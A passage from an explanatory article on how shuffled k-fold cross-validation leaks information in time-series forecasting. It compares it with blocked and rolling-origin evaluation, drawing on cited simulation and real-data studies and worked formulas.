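For such a model, the shuffled error estimate is 36 percent too low if the user needs forecasts one step ahead and 86 percent too low at ten steps. A lag table fixes the horizon of a purely autoregressive model, but a model that fills in values has no fixed horizon. Shuffling tests it at a distance of one or two rows, whatever horizon the user needs.

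### The date as an input

The date is the simplest input that lets a model find a row's neighbours. A deep decision tree whose only input is the date roughly copies the value from the nearest training date. In the example, its error under shuffled five-fold cross-validation is 0.21, compared with 0.92 for a model that always predicts the sample mean of 200 values.

After the end of the series, the tree can only repeat the last value it trained on. That works well one step ahead, where its error is 0.20, but ten steps ahead its error is 1.30, compared with 1.06 for the sample mean. Shuffling makes the tree look more than four times as accurate as the mean, although its error is 23 percent higher ten steps ahead.

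Any input that moves steadily with time, such as a row number, a cumulative sales total or a customer number assigned in order, can take the place of the date. The month of the year is much safer on its own because it groups rows from every year, but combined with the year it identifies a short stretch of the series. Adding lags does not help, because a model with both lags and the date can still combine the values before and after the test row.

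### Smoothing when errors are correlated

Statisticians encountered this problem decades ago when they fitted smooth trends to data. A kernel smoother estimates the trend at each date as a weighted average of nearby observations, and the bandwidth determines how far that average reaches. Statisticians often choose the bandwidth by leave-one-out cross-validation, which picks the value that best predicts each observation from the others.

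Suppose the true trend is flat at zero and the errors around it follow a first-order autoregression with variance 1. The smoother averages the m rows on each side of the one left out. When m is large, its expected leave-one-out error is approximately

1 + (1 − 2S) / (2m), where S = φ / (1 − φ)

The noise in the average adds (1 + 2S)/(2m) to the cross-validation error, and its correlation with the left-out value subtracts 4S/(2m), leaving a net term of (1 − 2S)/(2m). If the errors are independent, S is zero and the cross-validation error falls as the window widens, which is right for a flat trend. Once φ exceeds one third, S exceeds one half and the net term becomes negative, so cross-validation selects narrower windows even though the trend is flat.

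When φ is 0.9, averaging just the two neighbours gives a leave-one-out error of 0.105, compared with about 1 for a very wide window. But the two-neighbour average estimates the flat trend with a mean squared error of 0.905, while the very wide window's error is close to zero.

Hart (1991), in *Kernel Regression Estimation with Time Series Errors*, proved a general version of this result. He kept the trend fixed and let the observations become denser, with positively correlated errors. If the correlation is strong enough, cross-validation almost certainly chooses a curve that runs nearly through every data point. For first-order autoregressive errors and a widely used kernel, the threshold is only 0.164 between neighbours, lower than in the flat-window example because his estimator gives the nearest rows more weight. Hart and Wehrly had already found examples of the problem in 1986.

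Hart explained this as a mismatch between predicting the observations, which cross-validation rewards, and estimating the trend. The two aims agree when errors are independent, because the trend is then the best prediction of a left-out observation. When errors are correlated, the best prediction also includes the errors of the neighbouring observations, as in the fill-in formula above, and a very rough curve comes close to that prediction.

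De Brabanter, De Brabanter and colleagues (2011), in *Kernel Regression in the Presence of Correlated Errors*, show how quickly the chosen bandwidth shrinks as the errors become more correlated. They generated 200 equally spaced observations around a smooth hump-shaped curve and used the same random noise to build four sets of errors, each more correlated than the last. The table gives the bandwidth as a fraction of the whole series.

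| Correlation between neighbouring errors | Ordinary cross-validation | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.14 | 0.034 | 0.12 |
| 0.37 | 0.0084 | 0.13 |
| 0.61 | 0.0072 | 0.13 |

A bandwidth of 0.09 covers 18 rows, while 0.0072 covers fewer than two. The correct bandwidth grows with positive correlation, because neighbouring observations contain less independent information and the smoother needs more of them. In large samples it grows by a factor of (1 + 2S) to the power one fifth. At a correlation of 0.61 that factor is 1.33, which raises the bandwidth from 0.09 to 0.12, close to the corrected choice. These figures come from a single set of random numbers, but they agree with the theory.

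The correction starts with a kernel that gives no weight to the date being estimated and little to the dates right next to it. De Brabanter and his colleagues derive a formula for the expected cross-validation error in which the term caused by correlation is proportional to the kernel's weight at its centre, so setting that weight to zero removes the term. Such a kernel estimates the trend less accurately, so they use it only to find how far the correlation extends. They then rerun cross-validation with an ordinary kernel, leaving out that many rows on each side of the test row.

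Other smoothers have the same weakness. *Nonparametric Regression with Correlated Errors* (Opsomer, Wang and Yang, 2001) reviews how several popular automatic methods break down, covering splines and wavelets as well as kernels. The danger is greatest when a forecaster has to extend the trend far into the future. A curve that follows every fluctuation ends close to the last observation, which is a reasonable starting point for a one-step forecast but a poor basis for forecasting a year ahead.

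### Targets that overlap in time

Overlapping targets can create a leak even in an unpredictable series. Suppose daily price changes are independent and the target is their average over the next ten days. Targets on neighbouring days share nine of their ten changes, so their correlation is 0.9. For targets two days apart, it is 0.8.

A model that averages the targets of the two neighbouring rows has an expected squared error of

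1 + (1 + 0.8)/2 − 2 · 0.9 = 0.1

as a fraction of the target's variance. It appears to explain 90 percent of the variation. In a real forecast it explains nothing, because every target that is complete on the forecast date covers only earlier days.

The model can do this without the date. A 60-day moving average shares 59 of its 60 values with the previous day's, and several such slow-moving inputs together can identify a short stretch of time almost as well as the date. A nearest-neighbour model or a deep tree then uses the target of an adjacent training row as its prediction. A linear model with a few lags cannot do this, which is why the bias calculated earlier for direct three-step forecasts was only about 3 percent. Purging removes the overlapping rows from the training set.

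### Many series on the same day

Forecasters often train one model on many series at once, such as the daily sales of 50 shops. A public holiday or a storm affects all of them. Suppose each shop's daily sales have a variance of 1, half from a shock common to all shops that day and half specific to the shop. Neither half is predictable in advance, so the expected squared error of a real forecast is 1.

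Shuffling individual shop-days into five folds means that, for each shop-day tested, the training set includes the same day's data from about 39 of the other 49 shops. A model that can identify the day estimates the common shock from their average, with an error of 0.5/39. Its total test error is 0.51, about half the true figure. If every shop has the same weather readings, they can identify the day as well as the date does.

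Putting all the rows for a day into the same fold prevents this leak, although neighbouring days still leak information if the common shock lasts longer than a day. Testing on shops the model has never seen does not prevent it, because the training set then contains other shops' sales for every test day. Such a test measures how well the model estimates sales at a new shop on a day that has already passed.

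### Windows cut from one recording

Engineers often cut a long sensor recording into thousands of short windows. Neighbouring windows are nearly identical, and shuffling scatters them across the folds.

Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, measured the effect on neural networks that predict the flight of a 27-gram drone. He kept 26 complete flights for testing and trained two versions of each network on 16,000 samples. One version trained only on other flights. For the other, he replaced a quarter of the samples with data from the test flights, and about 90 percent of the replacements lay inside the stretches used for testing. Both versions used the same validation data, and he repeated the training with 20 random seeds.

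The typical position error one second ahead fell from 0.299 to 0.262 metres, or 12.1 percent. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.0735 to 0.0011 metres, just including zero. Shulman had decided in advance that a positive result required an interval entirely below zero, so he reported the main result as negative. At half a second and two seconds, the errors were 17.8 and 10.4 percent lower, with intervals that excluded zero. A second network, which used position relative to the planned path, had errors about 16 percent lower at all three horizons. The effect is probably real, but modest given how much data was leaked.

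An earlier, exploratory version of the experiment suggested a large effect, but its two training sets differed in size and its validation data could include the test flights, so the comparison did not isolate a single cause.

Copying test rows into the training data inflates the scores of flexible models most. Roth (2026) did this in one experiment in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, a study of 2,047 classification datasets, and scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The copies inflated the AUC of unrestricted decision trees more than that of logistic regression, by 0.011 at a 5 percent duplication rate and by 0.064 at 30 percent. Because the copies were exact and the rows in these datasets are treated as independent, the figures describe memorisation in general but do not measure the size of the effect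 in a time series.

### The LSTM experiment

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, report some of the largest recent figures for leakage in k-fold. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, on 1,462 daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017 to predict the temperature one, two or three days ahead from the previous ten days. In the version they call leaky, they cut the series into windows before dividing it into training and test data. In the clean version, they divided the series first and then cut windows within each part.

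| Horizon | Tenfold, clean | Tenfold, leaky | Holdout, clean | Holdout, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.94 | 1.86 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 2 days | 2.09 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.80 |
| 3 days | 2.89 | 2.30 | 2.03 | 1.98 |

*Root mean squared error in degrees, averaged over repeated runs.*

Albelali and Ahmed conclude that cutting the windows too early lowers the 10-fold cross-validation error by 19 percent at two days and 21 percent at three. But each fold in this comparison was an unbroken block of time, so only windows near the edges of a block could overlap the training data.

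Each fold contained about 145 windows. At a horizon of two days, a window and its target span 12 days, so at most 11 test windows at each end of a fold share days with training windows. Those 22 windows make up 15 percent of the fold. If they are about as hard to predict as the rest, predicting them all perfectly would reduce the mean squared error by only 15 percent. The reported fall from 2.09 to 1.68 is a 35 percent reduction in mean squared error.

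Much of the overlap is also harmless. At the start of a fold, the test windows take some of their inputs from the preceding training block, which a real forecaster would also know. At the end of a fold, some test targets reappear as inputs in later training windows. The network's only inputs are lags, so this is the same reuse of values that does little harm in a well-fitted autoregression.

Something else must explain most of the difference. The clean error at two days varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with 0.01 for the leaky version. The leaky tenfold error was also lower at two days than at one, although forecasting further ahead should be harder and the holdout errors did rise with the horizon. If the software joined the two remaining parts of the series before cutting the clean windows, some training windows would also have combined data from either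 side of a gap of almost five months.

In another of their comparisons, with 50 passes through the training data, tenfold cross-validation gave an error of 1.67 with random splits and 1.85 with sequential ones. Shuffling gives almost every test window close neighbours in the training set, and a flexible network might exploit them. Part of the 10 percent difference could also arise because sequential folds hold out whole stretches of unusual weather, so the comparison suggests a leak but does not measure its size.

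### Separating time order from training size

Rolling-origin evaluation trains its early models on less data, so comparing it directly with shuffled k-fold mixes the effect of training size with the effect of time order.

Roth separated the two causes with a third procedure, which uses the same growing training sizes as the rolling evaluation but puts the rows in random order. The difference in AUC between this shuffled control and the rolling evaluation is the effect of time order alone.

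| Datasets | Number | Average inflation of AUC | Share with inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine timestamps | 14 | 0.023 | 57% |
| Exchange rates | 92 | −0.006 | 42% |
| Columns that only look like dates | 23 | 0.002 | not given |

Roth included the exchange rates as a check, expecting no usable pattern over time, and the results matched that expectation. Among the datasets with genuine timestamps, the inflation was about 0.03 for an electricity market and 0.02 for road safety. For credit card fraud, it was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but only 0.013 on the full 284,000.

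The average of 0.023 is weak evidence for a typical effect because it comes from 14 datasets, of which only eight showed any inflation. If it includes the 0.12 for the fraud sample, that one dataset accounts for more than a third of the total. The measure also combines two effects of shuffling. When training rows come from the same period as the test rows, the model can learn what nearby outcomes were, and it also learns about recent changes in the process. Roth attributes the inflation mainly to the changes in the process.

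### Leaks that survive time order

A time-ordered split controls which rows the model trains on. It does not control how someone calculated the values in those rows.

**Filters.** A centred moving average is the clearest case, because it includes later values. Take a series x of independent values, which nobody can forecast, and smooth it over three periods before splitting:

z(t) = [x(t−1) + x(t) + x(t+1)] / 3

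A forecaster who predicts x(t) from the smoothed value one period earlier is using an input that already contains x(t). A regression on that input alone appears to explain a third of the variance. With x(t−1) and x(t−2) as further inputs, the regression recovers the target exactly, since

x(t) = 3·z(t−1) − x(t−1) − x(t−2)

Rolling-origin evaluation would give an error of zero. Seasonal adjustment can leak in the same way when its filter uses data from both sides of a dividing date, so the forecaster should recompute the filter at each one, using only the data available by then.

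*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a paper on software for detecting leakage in biomedical models, shows that leakage can inflate a score even when the split is sound. In a simulation of 40 patients measured three times each, all of a patient's measurements stayed in the same fold. Adding an input calculated from the patients' outcomes still raised the AUC from 0.54, close to guessing, to 0.92.

**Scaling and input selection.** Subtracting the mean of the whole series and dividing by its standard deviation usually does much less harm. In an ordinary least-squares regression with an intercept, it doesn't change the predictions, because the coefficients adjust to any scale. Roth found that scaling on all the data changed the AUC by less than 0.005 on average, even in samples of 50 rows. But his rows were not a time series, and scaling can matter more when a series has a trend. If a program scales a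 rising series so that its highest value, which lies in the test period, becomes 1, a network whose outputs cannot exceed 1 can never overshoot that value.

Choosing inputs by their relation to the target over the whole series is riskier when there are many candidates. In Roth's experiments, selecting them this way raised the AUC by an average of 0.001 in 72 datasets with few inputs and 0.018 in 49 datasets with more than one input for every ten rows.

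**Revised data.** Statistical agencies publish first estimates of figures such as economic growth and revise them later. A forecaster who downloads today's version of an old series tests with numbers that did not exist at the time. Suppose the target equals 0.8 times last quarter's growth plus a shock with variance 0.36, and that first estimates of growth differ from the final figures by an independent error with variance 0.25. A test on final figures gives an expected squared error of 0.36. The same model applied to first estimates has an expected squared error of 0.36 + 0.64 · 0.25, or 0.52, so the test understates the error by 31 percent. To avoid this, the forecaster needs a copy of the data as it stood on each forecast date.

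Shuffled folds can test a model on recordings and conditions it has already seen. *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims* (Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a classifier that detects holes in a pipe from pressure readings. The laboratory data covered 15 combinations of gas and liquid speed. Each combination had three 30-second recordings, one with no hole open, one with a single hole open and one with two.

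Training on the early part of the data and testing on the later part gave an accuracy of 93.3 percent. Holding out all the recordings for one combination of speeds at a time, and removing the speeds from the model's inputs, lowered accuracy to 59.1 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. The change of split accounted for about 31 of the 34 percentage points lost. The classifier also raised a false alarm for 34 percent of the windows with no hole open.

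Each combination and hole state has only one recording, so a classifier can identify the hole state by recognising the recording. A time-ordered split doesn't prevent this, because it leaves part of every recording in the training set. The higher figure would be useful only to an operator who already had labelled recordings from the same pipe under the same conditions. An operator facing new flow speeds needs the lower figure.

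When a model trains on many series that end on different dates, testing on the last fifth of each can let later data into the training set. If one shop's records end in 2020 and another's in 2023, the second shop's training data cover the first shop's test period. The model can then learn from the second shop about any shock that hit both during that period. Splitting every series at the same date prevents this.

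Some forecasting models come pretrained on large public collections of series, and users apply them to their own data with little or no further fitting. Splitting the user's series by date does not affect that earlier training. The model may have memorised the test series if the collection contains it, or learned how a recession or an epidemic unfolded from related series covering the same months. A model trained on data up to the end of 2025 therefore cannot be tested cleanly on 2024 unless its developers can show that the collection contained nothing related to the test series. Testing only on dates after the training data end is safer, but it leaves few test points for a new model, especially at long horizons.

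## Which procedure came closest in head-to-head tests?

Researchers can test whether k-fold's extra test points make up for its leaks. As in the 2012 experiment, they hold back the end of a series and use each procedure to estimate a model's error from the earlier data. They then refit the model to all the earlier data and measure its actual error on the held-back end. The best procedure is the one whose estimates come closest to the actual error over many series.

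### Simulated series with and without drift

Schnaubelt's 2019 tests on drift were the most informative, because he simulated the series and controlled how each one changed. He generated 1,000 series of 10,000 values from each of eleven processes. His models forecast each value from the five before it.

He held back the last 2,000 values and estimated the error from the first 8,000. With ten-fold cross-validation, he tested on all 8,000. For rolling-origin evaluation, he used ten dividing dates, trained on at least 3,200 values and tested on the other 4,800. In the growing-window version, he tested each model on only the next 480 values. In another version, called "to the end" below, he tested each model on everything up to value 8,000. He also tried last-block holdouts of 10 and 30 percent.

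His error measure was the share of variance that the forecasts leave unexplained:

unexplained share = Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean of the test values. The table gives the average squared miss for a linear regression, multiplied by 100.

| Process | Shuffled tenfold | Blocked tenfold | Growing window | To the end | Last 30% | Last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.087 |
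| Mean drifts at random | 2.30 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.35 | 1.64 | 0.98 |
| Lag coefficients shrink by 10% | 0.190 | 0.167 | 0.094 | 0.085 | 0.088 | 0.119 |
| Lag coefficients drift at random | 2.61 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 0.94 |
| Lag coefficients follow a cycle | 0.277 | 0.265 | 0.301 | 0.339 | 0.428 | 0.487 |
| Shock variance falls by 99% | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.111 |

An entry of 0.031 means a typical miss of 1.8 percentage points, and an entry of 2.61 means a typical miss of 16 points. K-fold did best on stationary series, while time-ordered testing did best when the coefficients shrank or drifted at random. Leaving a gap of five values on each side of the blocks changed almost nothing.

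A random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a small neural network gave broadly similar rankings. The main exception was a sliding window of 3,200 values, which worked poorly with the random forest. On stationary series, the sliding window's squared miss was 37 percent larger than the growing window's, probably because the forest needed more training data.

### Why k-fold's lead on stationary series looks small

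On stationary series, the growing window's squared miss was only 13 percent larger than shuffled k-fold's. Schnaubelt measured the held-back error on only 2,000 values, so, as in the 2012 experiment, noise in that error makes k-fold's advantage look smaller than it is.

If the test errors are independent and equally variable, the squared miss should be proportional to

1/(number of test values) + 1/2,000

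The first term is the noise in the estimate, and the second is the noise in the held-back error. This correction is not in Schnaubelt's paper, but it reproduces his results closely. The table shows each procedure relative to shuffled k-fold.

| Procedure | Test values | Squared miss, formula | Squared miss, simulation | Variance of the estimate alone, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tenfold | 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
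| Growing window | 4,800 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.7 |
| To the end | about 2,800 | 1.37 | 1.33 | 2.8 |
| Last 30% | 2,400 | 1.47 | 1.48 | 3.3 |
| Last 10% | 800 | 2.80 | 2.81 | 10.0 |

The to-the-end version tests on 4,800 values but counts the latest ones many times, so they are equivalent to only about 2,800 equally weighted values.

By this formula, noise in the held-back error makes up 80 percent of k-fold's squared miss. Without that noise, the typical miss would be 0.8 percentage points for k-fold, 1.0 for the growing window and 2.5 for the last tenth. The calculated variance of the growing-window estimate is about 1.7 times that of k-fold, but the true ratio may be nearer 1.4 because part of the growing window's squared miss in the simulation was bias.

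The problem is worse for short series. Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the simulations of Bergmeir and his co-authors with series of 200 values and held back the last 60. With Gaussian errors, the root mean squared error measured on 60 values typically differs from its true value by about 9 percent, so even a perfect estimate of the true value would typically differ from the measured one by about that much.

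Their results for these stationary series were mixed. For a third-order autoregression, three versions of rolling-origin evaluation had the best average ranks, and repeated holdout ranked ahead of shuffled k-fold. Blocked k-fold did best when each value depended on the current and previous shock. For the seasonal process, the procedures differed little. A single holdout did clearly poorly for the autoregression, which supports their objection that earlier experiments had compared k-fold with only one time-ordered test.

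### Why k-fold fails under drift

Schnaubelt derived an approximate formula for the effect of drift on a first-order autoregression whose coefficient φ changes over time. Dates run from 0 at the start of the series to 1 at its end. The model trains on a stretch of length b centred on date t, then forecasts at date v.

If the fitted coefficient is φ̂, the expected squared error at date v is the variance of the shocks plus (φ(v) − φ̂)² times the variance of the series. Schnaubelt averaged this over possible training samples, divided by the variance of the series and subtracted the result from 1. This gives

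explained share ≈ φ(v)² − [φ(v) − φ(t) + b²μ(t)/24]² − (1 − φ(t)²)/(bT)

The first term is the share that a perfect model could explain at date v. The second is the loss from learning an outdated coefficient, where μ(t) corrects for change that speeds up or slows down. The third is the loss from estimating the coefficient with only bT values.

Schnaubelt explained his results mainly by the second and third terms. Time-ordered procedures reduce the loss from drift by testing closer to their training data, while k-fold reduces the estimation loss by training on more data. However, the first term matters far more when the terms are calculated with actual numbers.

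Suppose φ starts at 0.8 and falls steadily by 10 percent over the series. A model fitted to the first 8,000 values learns a coefficient of about 0.768, while the average coefficient in the held-back end is 0.728. The second term is then about 0.0016 and the third is 0.00005. But the share of the variance that a perfect model could explain falls from an average of 0.59 in the first 8,000 values to 0.53 in the held-back end. K-fold would put the unexplained share at 41 percent, when it is about 47 percent in the held-back end.

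K-fold's error estimate is too low here because it tests on older values, which were easier to predict. Schnaubelt also mentions this falling predictability when he discusses the direction of the bias. If predictability falls over time, the bias should depend on how old the test values are, and his results for shrinking coefficients fit this well.

| Procedure | Average time from test values to held-back end, as a share of the series | Average miss, percentage points |
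|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tenfold | 0.50 | −3.2 |
| Blocked tenfold | 0.50 | −3.0 |
| Growing window | 0.34 | −1.8 |
| To the end | 0.23 | −1.5 |
| Last 30% | 0.22 | −1.5 |
| Last 10% | 0.14 | −0.8 |

The bias is nearly proportional to the age of the tests. Shuffled and blocked k-fold are almost equally biased, so training on later rows seems to add little bias, as expected for models that use only lags.

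Time-ordered procedures do better under drift largely because they don't test on the oldest data. Li proved that if a procedure never trains on data later than its test data, its smallest training share and the share of the series it tests on cannot add up to more than 100 percent. Schnaubelt's growing window reaches this limit, with a smallest training share of 40 percent and tests on the remaining 60 percent. Li treats wide test coverage as desirable because it reduces noise and includes more kinds of conditions, but under steady drift it also means testing on older data.

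A forecaster can keep many tests and give the recent ones more weight. The to-the-end version already does this, giving the last 480 test values 29 percent of the weight and the first 480 1 percent. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) studies a more general version with a sliding training window, in which the forecaster fixes a weight for each test before seeing the data. Giving recent tests more weight reduces the bias but lowers the effective number of test values, so the best weights depend on how fast the series is changing.

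Random drift is harder to correct for. When the coefficients drifted at random, shuffled k-fold typically missed by 16 points, but its signed misses averaged only −3.3. The future was sometimes easier to predict than the past and sometimes harder, so no fixed correction would have helped much.

Testing on older data is useful when conditions recur, as in the simulated cyclical process. A recent block may cover only an unusual part of the cycle, while tests over the whole series give a better average. Blocked k-fold had the smallest squared miss in that simulation, slightly more than half that of holding out the last tenth of the series.

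### How the error measure changes the result

Schnaubelt chose a scale-free measure so that he could compare different series, but that choice affects how serious each kind of drift looks.

In the example with the shrinking coefficient, k-fold's estimate of the unexplained share was about 6 percentage points too low. But if the shocks have a variance of 1, the mean squared error is about 1.001 in the k-fold test and 1.003 on the held-back end of the series, a difference of about 0.3 percent. The two measures differ because the series became less variable while the forecast errors stayed almost the same size. The bias therefore matters to a forecaster who reports the share of variance explained, but hardly at all to one who reports the mean squared error.

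A larger change would also increase the squared error. If the true coefficient were 0.7 and the model still used 0.9, the expected squared error would be about 8 percent above the minimum.

The scale-free measure doesn't show how far off the estimates are when the variance of the shocks changes. In Schnaubelt's simulation, this variance fell smoothly by 99 percent, but k-fold still did well on that measure because both the squared errors and the variance of the series had fallen. In plain squared error, k-fold's estimate would have been about 16 times the true error, the growing window's 5.6 times, and the last tenth's 1.9 times. They differ, again, because of how far back each procedure's tests go.

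The measure probably also exaggerates the failure of shuffled k-fold when the mean drifts. Suppose a series has independent shocks with variance 1 around a mean that follows a random walk, and the mean's variance reaches 1 by the end of the series. A shuffled test set is spread over the first 8,000 values, so it includes most of the mean's movement, and its variance averages about 1.13. The average is about 1.03 for the held-back end and 1.01 for a block of 800 values. If the squared error is 1 in all three, dividing it by the variance gives unexplained shares of 88, 97 and 99 percent.

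Shuffled k-fold would therefore look about 9 points too optimistic even though the forecast errors are the same size throughout. In the simulation, its estimate was 9.6 points too low on average, compared with 2.5 points too low for blocked k-fold. The measure cannot fully explain these gaps, because it alone would make the blocked estimate too high. A model with a fixed intercept also does worse when the mean moves away from its past average.

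This example assumes a larger drift than Schnaubelt reports. He gives the typical movement of the mean as 0.1, but a related process in his study has an average of 100 jumps of variance 0.01 each, which implies a movement of 1. The two processes gave similar results, so the larger value is more plausible.

### How much drift makes k-fold worse

Schnaubelt also varied how fast the lag coefficients shrank, using series of 10,000 values and a linear regression. When the coefficients shrank by less than about 6 percent in total, k-fold and rolling-origin evaluation had similar squared misses. Between 6 and 18 percent, rolling-origin evaluation was clearly better. Above 18 percent, testing only on the last tenth was best.

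The upper limit agrees with a simple calculation. When the coefficients shrank by 10 percent, the bias was −1.5 points for the to-the-end version and −0.8 for the last tenth, but the last tenth had more variance. If the bias grows in proportion to the shrinkage and the variances stay the same, the last tenth's lower bias outweighs its extra variance once the shrinkage reaches about 18 percent.

These limits apply to the unexplained share. When Schnaubelt's models predicted only whether the next value would rise or fall, time-ordered testing became clearly better only when the decline reached about 15 percent.

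He then fixed the decline at 10 percent and varied the length of the series from 250 to 50,000 values. Below about 2,000 values, k-fold came closest, especially in its blocked form. In the longest series, testing on the last tenth came closest, because noise shrinks as the series grows while the bias from testing on old data stays the same.

The threshold of 2,000 values may not hold for other series, because the coefficients in this simulation declined by 10 percent whether the series had 250 values or 50,000. A longer real record usually covers more years, so it may contain more drift. Recording the same period more often adds data without adding drift, which is closer to what Schnaubelt simulated.

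Cerqueira and colleagues found no such reversal on real series. In the 2020 version of their study, they took 90 series and increased the data available for estimation from 100 values towards 1,000, always measuring the true error on the next 100 values. The ranking of the procedures stayed about the same. But with only 100 values to measure it on, the true error was uncertain by about 7 percent, so they could have missed a modest effect.

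### Real series

The main comparison in the 2020 study covered 174 real series, including financial, energy and weather data. Each had at least 500 values, and Cerqueira and colleagues cut the longest to 4,000. They held back the last 30 percent of each series and ranked eleven procedures by how close their estimates of root mean squared error came to the error on the held-back data. A statistical test rejected stationarity in 77 of the series and did not reject it in the other 97.

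On the 97 stationary series, blocked k-fold had the best average rank, and the shuffled procedures were among the worst. On the 77 non-stationary series, repeated holdout was best, followed by blocked k-fold, and shuffled k-fold was last. A Bayesian analysis that treated differences of up to 2.5 percent as ties supported both winners. The results were similar for a rule-based model, a random forest and a penalised linear regression.

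The researchers had found a different result for stationary series in their 2019 preprint. They used 62 series, half of them stationary. Shuffled k-fold came first on the stationary series, with repeated holdout second. On the 31 non-stationary series, single and repeated holdouts were best, and shuffled k-fold was again one of the worst.

Chance could account for much of this reversal, though the change in the mix of series may also have contributed. If eleven procedures were equally good, the average ranks of the best and worst would still differ by nearly two places over 31 independent series, and by about one over 97. The later result for stationary series therefore deserves more weight. Shuffled k-fold did poorly on non-stationary series in both versions, so that finding is more secure.

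Average ranks also don't show the size of the differences. A procedure that is slightly better on most series can rank above one that avoids occasional large errors. Results varied widely between series, but blocked k-fold came first on more of the 174 series than any other procedure.

The success of repeated holdout on non-stationary series fits the explanation that more recent tests give better estimates. Cerqueira and colleagues trained each model on 60 percent of the available data and tested it on the next 10 percent. On a scale from 0 at the start of the data to 1 at the end, the average test position was 0.80, compared with 0.50 in k-fold and 0.55 in growing-window rolling-origin evaluation, where tests began after only a tenth of the data. Repeated holdout thus combined recent tests with large training sets.

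Starting the tests later would make the growing window more like the procedure with random dividing dates, so the study does not show that random dividing dates are better than regular ones. Among the rolling procedures, a growing window tested in blocks ranked above a sliding window, a version with a gap, and versions that refitted the model after every value.

The division into stationary and non-stationary series is also less useful in practice than it appears. Cerqueira and colleagues classified each series as a whole, but a forecaster can test only the part already observed and may miss a change that has just begun. A short series can pass a stationarity test because it has too little data to reveal a slow change.

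### Data with many rows close together in time

Shuffled k-fold consistently overestimated performance in tests on stocks, social media posts and sensor networks. The data in all three contained many rows from the same or nearby dates.

Schnaubelt used daily returns of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2015. In each of 1,000 repetitions, he drew a random period of about five years and 250 stocks. After he calculated the inputs, 1,000 trading days, or 250,000 rows, remained. The models used past returns to predict whether a stock would do better than the median stock on the same day.

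| Average miss in the rate of wrong predictions, percentage points | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled tenfold | −0.89 | −0.50 |
| Blocked tenfold | −0.41 | −0.30 |
| Growing window | −0.27 | −0.25 |
| To the end | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Last 10% | −0.19 | −0.17 |

These errors are large for such a difficult task. Models of this kind are typically right about 54 percent of the time, only 4 points better than guessing, so an error of 0.89 points would inflate their apparent advantage by more than a fifth.

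All the procedures overestimated accuracy, so the models probably became less accurate over time. Shuffling instead of blocking added 0.48 points of bias for the random forest but only 0.20 for logistic regression. Shuffled and blocked k-fold use equally old test data, so drift alone cannot easily explain the added bias. A leak from other stocks on the same day is a likely cause, because a flexible model like the random forest can make more use of it.

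The bias was not offset by lower variance. For the random forest, the shuffled estimate had slightly higher variance than the to-the-end version. K-fold had more test rows, but the outcomes for 250 stocks on the same day are not independent.

In *How to evaluate sentiment classifiers for Twitter time-ordered data?* (2018), Mozetič, Torgo and colleagues trained a model to classify posts as negative, neutral or positive. They collected almost 1.5 million labelled posts in 13 languages and divided them into 138 pairs of earlier and later data. In nearly every pair, the later part contained the next 10,000 posts.

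The model's score was Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The true scores were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5.

| Procedure | Median miss in alpha |
|---|---|
| Shuffled tenfold | +0.046 |
| Blocked tenfold, two versions | +0.009 and +0.013 |
| Repeated time-ordered tests, three versions | −0.020 to −0.031 |

A higher alpha means a better model, so an estimate above the actual alpha is too optimistic. Blocked k-fold was significantly more accurate than shuffled k-fold at the 1 percent level. Mozetič and colleagues found no significant difference between the best blocked and the best time-ordered procedure.

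The time-ordered estimates were probably too pessimistic because they trained on less data than the final model did. Shuffling did worst on the Albanian posts, where its median miss was 0.206 even though the true scores ranged only from 0.08 to 0.21. The Albanian labels were poor, so this case may not be typical. The 138 pairs also provide less evidence than 138 independent pairs would, because each language's longer training sets include its shorter ones.

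These results concern a somewhat different task, since the classifier judged each post from its words instead of forecasting a later value from earlier ones. Drift came from new topics and vocabulary. The researchers did not remove replies and reposts, which could put almost the same text in both training and test data.

Sensor networks add a second source of leakage, because nearby places often have similar readings. Oliveira, Torgo and Santos Costa (2018), in *Evaluation Procedures for Forecasting with Spatio-Temporal Data*, compared procedures on 96 simulated datasets and 17 real ones, including air pollution, weather and soil conditions. They held back the last 20 percent of the dates and used a linear regression and a random forest.

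On the stationary simulated data, all the procedures gave estimates centred near the true error. On the real data, shuffled k-fold underestimated the error in more than 75 percent of cases. Neither keeping each location's whole history in one part nor assigning whole dates to parts at random solved the problem. The estimates improved when the researchers tested on unbroken stretches of time.

The type of model mattered here too. Among nine versions of k-fold on the real data, ordinary shuffling had the second-best average rank for the linear regression and the worst for the random forest. These rankings are uncertain because they come from 17 datasets, six of them from one network in Beijing, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Oliveira and colleagues concluded that the time-ordered procedures were generally less accurate than the best blocked ones but rarely underestimated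 the error.

### One model for many series

These studies mostly predate the large neural networks that forecasters now train on thousands of series at once. In *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026) tested ten neural network designs on 11 collections totaling 5,776 series. They compared the usual split by date with several procedures that also divide the series themselves into training and test groups.

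In the usual split, the model trains on the earlier part of every series and forecasts the next stretch. In the alternatives, it trains on the earlier part of some series and forecasts the later part of others. One alternative is a form of k-fold in which each fold is a group of series, and every test period still comes after the training period. The study therefore didn't test shuffled or blocked k-fold over time.

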